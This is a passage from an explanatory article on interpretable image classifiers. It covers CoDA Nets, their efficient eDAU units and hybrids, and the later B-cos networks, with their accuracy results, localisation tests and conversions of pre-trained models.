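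The choice of protocol can also change which method scores highest. Without fine-tuning, Grad-CAM had the highest score on the ordinary ResNet-50, at 0.342 against 0.261 for the Integrated Gradients variant, but with fine-tuning the variant scored higher than Grad-CAM.

### Randomising the parameters

Böhle and colleagues also ran the randomisation check of Adebayo and colleagues on a CoDA Net. The contribution maps changed markedly with every layer they randomised, so they concluded that the network passed. They judged the change by eye from example images and did not measure how similar the maps were.

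Passing this check shows that the maps do more than trace the outlines in the photograph, but it is a minimum requirement, because a map calculated directly from the network's weights should change when those weights do. The signs in an ordinary classifier's Input×Gradient map also changed, so the check does little to distinguish CoDA Nets from ReLU networks.

### The effect of raising the temperature

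The most direct evidence that alignment matters comes from training the same small network on CIFAR-10 at different temperatures. At higher temperatures, the maps localised the correct images better, and the network's confidence fell less as the least important pixels were removed.

All these networks have the same architecture and are dynamic linear, so their contributions add up exactly to the output at every temperature. The improvement must therefore come from something else that the higher temperature changed in training, and Böhle and colleagues had predicted stronger alignment. Comparing these networks with each other avoids most of the problems of comparing a CoDA Net with a ResNet, which differs in many other ways.

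The improvement in localisation at higher temperatures could still have another explanation. The tests measure the maps, not the angles between weights and inputs. A higher temperature also keeps the loss from levelling off early, so the network may have learned more class-specific features, which would improve localisation too. This effect is hard to separate from that of better alignment, because learning such features in a CoDA Net partly consists of aligning the weights with them.

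On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell slightly, from 93.6% at T = 10, the best result, to 93.2% at T = 1,000, or about 40 more mistakes on the 10,000 test images. Böhle and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

The penalty on the entries of W(x) had a similar effect at first. Without it, the maps of the networks in that experiment were noisy and hard to interpret. Readable maps therefore depend on the training as well as on building the network out of DAUs. A larger penalty continued to improve localisation but made the predictions less robust to missing pixels, whereas raising the temperature did not have this drawback.

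### Whether people can use the maps

Neither paper reports a study with human participants. The evidence that people can interpret the maps is the localisation scores and example images, and the ImageNet examples come from the network's most confident predictions. On photographs of peacocks, for example, the contributions highlight the eyespots on the feathers, which are too fine for Grad-CAM to resolve. Such examples don't show whether the maps help people predict the network's mistakes or notice when it relies on the wrong feature.

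*B-cos LM* (2025) reports a human evaluation of explanations for language models. The B-cos explanations were easier to interpret than those of the baseline methods and agreed better with human judgement, and the differences were statistically significant. This is encouraging for the general approach, but the result may not carry over to images, because reading highlighted words is different from reading coloured pixels.

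Arya, Agnihotri and colleagues (2025) reported a less favourable result for chest X-rays in *Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Artifact-free B-cos Networks*. Standard B-cos networks gave competitive diagnoses, but their maps contained severe aliasing artefacts, which are false patterns that arise when a network reduces the resolution of its input. The researchers considered these maps unsuitable for clinical use and removed the artefacts by changing how the network reduces resolution. CoDA Nets also reduce resolution internally, by skipping positions, so their maps could have the same problem.

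## Cheaper units, hybrid networks and the move to B-cos

CoDA Nets are slow to train because every DAU computes a new weight vector at every position in the image. A unit that covers a 3×3 patch with 64 channels has 576 inputs, so it needs 576 new weights at each position, and a layer contains many such units. The first CoDA paper reported no results on the full 1,000-class ImageNet dataset. In the journal paper, Böhle, Fritz and Schiele reduced the computation each unit needs and combined CoDA layers with ordinary ones. In 2022 they stopped computing a new weight vector for each input.

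### The eDAU

Limiting the length of the weight vector takes a lot of computation because a DAU has to compute every entry of ABx before dividing it by its length. The "efficient DAU" (eDAU) of Böhle and colleagues leaves out the vector b and divides by an upper bound on the length, which is easier to compute.

Each entry of ABx is the dot product of one row of A with Bx, which has only r entries. A dot product is never larger than the product of the two vectors' lengths, so each entry is at most the length of its row times ‖Bx‖. Squaring these limits, adding them up and taking the square root gives

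‖ABx‖ ≤ ‖A‖_F ‖Bx‖.

Here ‖A‖_F is the Frobenius norm of A, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The eDAU's weight vector is

w(x) = ABx / (‖A‖_F ‖Bx‖).

Its length cannot exceed 1, so the output still cannot exceed ‖x‖. The output can also be regrouped:

eDAU(x) = (ABx)ᵀx / (‖A‖_F ‖Bx‖) = (Bx)ᵀ(Aᵀx) / (‖A‖_F ‖Bx‖).

The last expression uses only Bx and Aᵀx, which have r entries each, so the unit can compute its output without computing w(x). If r is 32, the unit with 576 inputs handles two lists of 32 numbers at each position instead of a list of 576 weights. The norm of A does not depend on the image, so the network computes it once for all positions.

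The contribution map still uses w(x). If software treats Bx/‖Bx‖ as a constant during the backward pass, the gradient of the output with respect to x is exactly w(x).

The looser bound lowers the output. In the earlier example with the input (3, 4) and the identity matrix, L2 scaling gave an output of 5. If A and B are both the identity matrix, ‖A‖_F is √2, so the eDAU outputs only 3.54. An eDAU's weight vector can reach length 1 only if all the columns of A lie along one line. Training can therefore raise the output by concentrating A on fewer directions as well as by improving alignment. This did no visible harm, as networks with L2 scaling, squashing and eDAUs all produced contribution maps that did well in the localisation and pixel-removal tests.

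The eDAU network reached 94.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with slightly fewer parameters than the networks using squashing (93.2%) and L2 scaling (93.0%). Böhle and colleagues attribute the gain to giving each eDAU its own matrix B, whereas the other networks share one B per layer. They also changed the normalisation, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of sharing B.

The savings were larger on bigger images. Böhle and colleagues trained the architecture from their 100-class ImageNet experiment for about 8,000 updates of 16 images each. The eDAU version used 9.7 GB of memory and took 8.7 minutes, while the squashing version used 30.0 GB and took 14.1 minutes. These updates cover about a tenth of ImageNet's 1.28 million training images, so at the same speed, one pass over the full dataset would take the eDAU network almost an hour and a half. Training usually takes dozens of passes.

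### Patch embeddings

Böhle and colleagues call the learned alternative to the six-channel encoding a patch embedding. This small ordinary convolution turned each 3×3 patch into 32 numbers. An eDAU network using it reached 94.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but it is easy to mistake the importance of an embedding for the importance of the pixels at the same position.

In a pixel-removal test, the network's confidence held up well when Böhle and colleagues set the least important embeddings to zero first, as it should if the ranking is right. Confidence fell faster when they instead blacked out the pixel at the centre of each patch, in the same order.

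One likely reason is that neighbouring patches overlap. A pixel at the centre of an unimportant patch can also lie at the edge of an important one, so removing that pixel damages the embeddings of both patches.

### Hybrid networks

An embedding can be much deeper than a single convolution. Böhle and colleagues used the first part of a pre-trained ResNet as a fixed embedding and trained CoDA layers on top of it as the classifier.

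For CIFAR-10, they divided a ResNet-56 into five segments: the first convolution, three groups of nine residual blocks, and the final classification layer. A residual block is a few layers with a connection that skips them. Starting from the end, they replaced up to four segments with CoDA layers, using three for each group of blocks and one for the final layer.

For ImageNet, Böhle and colleagues replaced up to five segments at the end of a ResNet-50 with one CoDA layer each. These segments were smaller, each a single residual block or the final layer. The late layers of a ResNet-50 have up to 2,048 channels, so a 3×3 patch can have 18,432 entries. The researchers therefore projected the inputs to fewer dimensions before applying the eDAUs.

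| Segments replaced | CIFAR-10 accuracy | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.4% | 76.1% |
| 1 | 93.6% | – |
| 2 | 93.4% | 74.7% |
| 3 | 93.6% | 73.3% |
| 4 | 93.8% | 71.7% |
| 5 | – | 71.4% |

On CIFAR-10, the hybrids were as accurate as the original network. On ImageNet, accuracy fell by up to 4.7 percentage points, even though the hybrids kept most of the 16 residual blocks. Böhle and colleagues expected better results from tuning the architecture or training the ResNet part further.

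ResNets are also dynamic linear, apart from their bias terms, so one can trace a hybrid network's class score back to any layer. Böhle and colleagues ran the localisation test on contribution maps at several depths. The maps localised well when the path back from the score passed only through CoDA layers, but less well once it included a ResNet segment. They call the depth to which the maps remain useful the "interpretable depth".

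This is good evidence that dynamic linearity alone does not make a map useful. The drop came later when CoDA layers replaced more of the ResNet, and tracing a score through more layers would not explain that, even if it is harder in any network. The maps leave out the bias terms of the ResNet segments, which may account for part of the drop.

A hybrid's map has the same limitation as one based on patch embeddings, but on a larger scale. It shows which positions in a feature map raised the score, but each position can depend on a large region of the photograph. The map also does not explain how the ResNet computed the features. Böhle and colleagues suggest restricting how much of the image each feature can depend on, so that the designer can choose how precisely the explanation locates the evidence.

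### Why Böhle changed the design

In his thesis, Böhle explains that he moved on from CoDA Nets because they do not scale easily to large classification problems. The hybrids scaled to the full ImageNet dataset only with a loss of accuracy. He calls CoDA Nets "a crucial proof of concept" and presents B-cos networks as a much simpler design based on the same two principles, dynamic linearity and pressure towards alignment.

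CVPR Daily, the conference's magazine, interviewed Böhle in 2022 and reported that the new method could make existing architectures more interpretable while mostly preserving their accuracy. Böhle was already working on vision transformers and hoped to extend the approach to language and audio.

### The B-cos transform

In *B-cos Networks*, Böhle, Fritz and Schiele returned to units whose weight vector stays fixed after training. The vector w always has length 1, and the unit computes

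B-cos(x; w) = ‖x‖ × |cos∠(x, w)|^B × sgn(cos∠(x, w)),

where sgn is 1 for a positive cosine and −1 for a negative one. The designer chooses the exponent B. With B = 1, this is an ordinary dot product. A larger B multiplies the dot product by |cos∠(x, w)|^(B−1), which shrinks the output when the weights and the input are poorly aligned.

With w = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (5, 0), a linear unit outputs 0.6 × 5 = 3. The cosine between w and x is 0.6, so a B-cos unit with B = 2 outputs 5 × 0.6² = 1.8. The input (3, 4) has the same length as x but points in the same direction as w, so both units output 5.

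The B-cos unit is also dynamic linear. For x = (5, 0), its effective weight vector is 0.6 × w = (0.36, 0.48), so the contributions are 1.8 and 0. A DAU can turn its weight vector towards each input, whereas a B-cos unit only changes the length of a fixed vector. It resembles a ReLU in this respect, but it scales the unit gradually instead of switching it fully on or off.

The exponent shrinks the output of a unit that cancels distractors in the way Kindermans and colleagues described. The weights (1, −1) from their example, scaled to length 1, give a linear output of 0.35 for the image (2.5, 2). With B = 2, the output is only 0.04, because the weights are almost at right angles to the image.

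Böhle, Fritz and Schiele illustrated how B affects training with two toy problems that shared one cluster of points but had different points in the other class. With B = 1, the best weights for recognising the shared cluster differed considerably between the two problems. With a large B, the weights pointed towards the cluster in both, so they described what the class looked like instead of how it differed from one particular alternative.

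The two designs compare as follows:

| | CoDA Net | B-cos network of 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of a unit | Computed from each input | Fixed direction, rescaled for each input |
| Largest possible output of a unit | ‖x‖ | ‖x‖ |
| Main control on alignment | Temperature T | Exponent B |
| Architecture | Purpose-built, or a hybrid | Standard architectures, with their linear layers replaced |
| Explanation | One matrix W(x) and its contribution maps | The same |
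| Image encoding | Six channels | Six channels |
| Loss | Binary cross-entropy | Binary cross-entropy |
| Localisation test | 3×3 grid | 3×3 grid |

Fixed weights also need much less storage. With 576 inputs and a rank of 32, the matrices A and B of one eDAU hold 36,864 numbers, while a B-cos unit stores 576, the same as an ordinary filter.

### Accuracy and the choice of B

On CIFAR-10, Böhle, Fritz and Schiele trained the same nine-layer network with different values of B. Each neuron consisted of two B-cos units and passed on the larger of their outputs. This operation, called MaxOut, keeps the network non-linear even at B = 1, where it is an ordinary piecewise linear network. The experiment could therefore compare networks with and without the extra pressure towards alignment.

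Localisation improved markedly as B increased, and the weights looked more like the objects in the images. Accuracy peaked at 93.8% with B = 1.25, then fell to 93.2% at B = 2 and 92.4% at B = 2.5. As with the temperature of a CoDA Net, stronger alignment reduced accuracy somewhat.

For ImageNet, four standard architectures were converted by replacing every linear layer with a B-cos version, again with MaxOut, and removing the ReLUs, max pooling and batch normalisation.

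| Architecture | B-cos | Conventional |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 69.6% | 69.0% |
| ResNet-34 | 71.7% | 73.3% |
| DenseNet-121 | 73.3% | 74.4% |
| Inception-v3 | 75.4% | 77.3% |

Three of the four B-cos networks lost between 1.1 and 1.9 percentage points. With longer training and a different learning-rate schedule, the B-cos DenseNet-121 matched the conventional network's 74.4%, although the conventional network had not received the same extra training.

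The B-cos ResNet-34 was about as accurate as the CoDA hybrid with five replaced segments (71.7% and 71.4%), although the hybrid started from the stronger ResNet-50. The B-cos network's maps also trace the score all the way back to the pixels. Its main drawback was that training and inference took up to 60% longer than in conventional networks of the same size. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele expected an optimised implementation to reduce this overhead.

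The B-cos maps came close to the best possible localisation score and beat every post-hoc method tested on the same networks. Before scoring the ImageNet maps, the researchers blurred the B-cos maps and those from every other method that does not rely on altering the image. Blurring can raise localisation scores, so these scores are not directly comparable with the unblurred results for CoDA Nets.

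Maps for units inside the DenseNet-121 showed that some responded specifically to wheels, faces or eyes, even when colour, size and pose varied. Several others responded to watermarks, which can help a classifier if they appear mainly in photographs of certain classes. Explanations should help people find undesirable shortcuts like this.

### Normalisation and vision transformers

*B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (Böhle, Singh and colleagues, 2023) put normalisation layers back into the design, but without bias terms, so that the contributions in convolutional networks still add up to the class score. A B-cos ResNet-50 reached 75.9% on ImageNet, 0.2 points below the conventional version. A conventional ResNet-50 trained without bias terms scored 2.4 points lower than the B-cos network, which suggests that removing biases can reduce accuracy more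 than aligning the weights does.

Some networks learned a substitute for the missing biases. The edges of the image made large positive contributions to every class, and the object then lowered the scores of the wrong classes. The contribution maps correctly highlighted the edges, but this made them hard to interpret. Subtracting the average map over all classes made the objects visible again. Böhle and colleagues also changed the training targets so that pushing the scores of wrong classes far below zero no longer reduced the loss.

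Vision transformers divide an image into patches and use attention layers to combine information from all of them. An attention layer outputs a weighted sum of its transformed inputs, with weights that depend on those inputs, so it is already dynamic linear. Böhle and colleagues replaced only the layer's final linear projection with a B-cos version.

The effect of B-cos on the accuracy of vision transformers depended on model size. On ImageNet, the B-cos version of the smallest standard model scored 10.3 points below the conventional version, while that of the second-largest scored 0.9 points below. When the researchers added four convolutional layers at the start, the B-cos version of the larger model reached 77.1%, 0.3 points above its conventional counterpart.

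Unlike in CoDA Nets, the pixel contributions in these transformers do not add up to the whole score, because part of it comes from the learned position code that a transformer adds to each patch. Böhle and colleagues found that this did not make the maps less interpretable.

### Converting pre-trained networks

Training a large model from scratch can cost millions of dollars, so Böhle's thesis proposed "B-cosifying" existing models by raising B and training them a little further. Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024) did this in *B-cosification*. A conventional network is already a B-cos network with B = 1, unnormalised weights and added biases. To make its first layer accept six colour channels, the researchers used half of each original weight for the colour and minus half for the inverted colour, which leaves the output unchanged when the input is normalised as usual. They then removed the biases,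 raised B to 2 and trained the network further.

Converting a DenseNet-121 was 4.7 times faster than training a B-cos network from scratch to the same accuracy, and converting a small vision transformer was 9 times faster. After one pass over the training data, the converted networks' explanations already resembled those of ordinary B-cos networks. Arya and colleagues also converted CLIP, a large model that matches images with text, and it remained competitive at classifying images into categories it had not been specifically trained on.

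The work of Arya and colleagues also changes the explanation of why alignment arises. The original argument relied on limiting the length of each unit's weights. But batch normalisation rescales a unit's outputs to a standard spread, so multiplying its weights by ten doesn't change the result. They therefore left the weights unnormalised, and the explanations remained good. In these networks, the pressure towards alignment must come mainly from the exponent, which makes a unit's response to well-aligned inputs stand out from its other responses.

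*B-cos LM* applies the same kind of conversion to pre-trained language models and combines it with task-specific fine-tuning, which such models usually need anyway. The converted models performed about as well as conventionally fine-tuned ones.

*COMiX* (Sivaprasad, Kangin, Fritz and colleagues, 2025) uses a B-cos network to explain a classification by pointing to similar parts of training images. The system first guesses that a new image belongs to the same class as the training image with the most similar features overall. It then selects the features most informative about that class, finds the training images that best match the new image on each feature, and takes a majority vote of their labels. The B-cos weights show which regions of the new image and the training image produced each match.

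Unlike earlier prototype networks, COMiX can trace each feature back to the pixels. However, the features it shows depend on its initial guess of the class, which uses all the features. The displayed matches alone therefore do not explain why COMiX considered that class.
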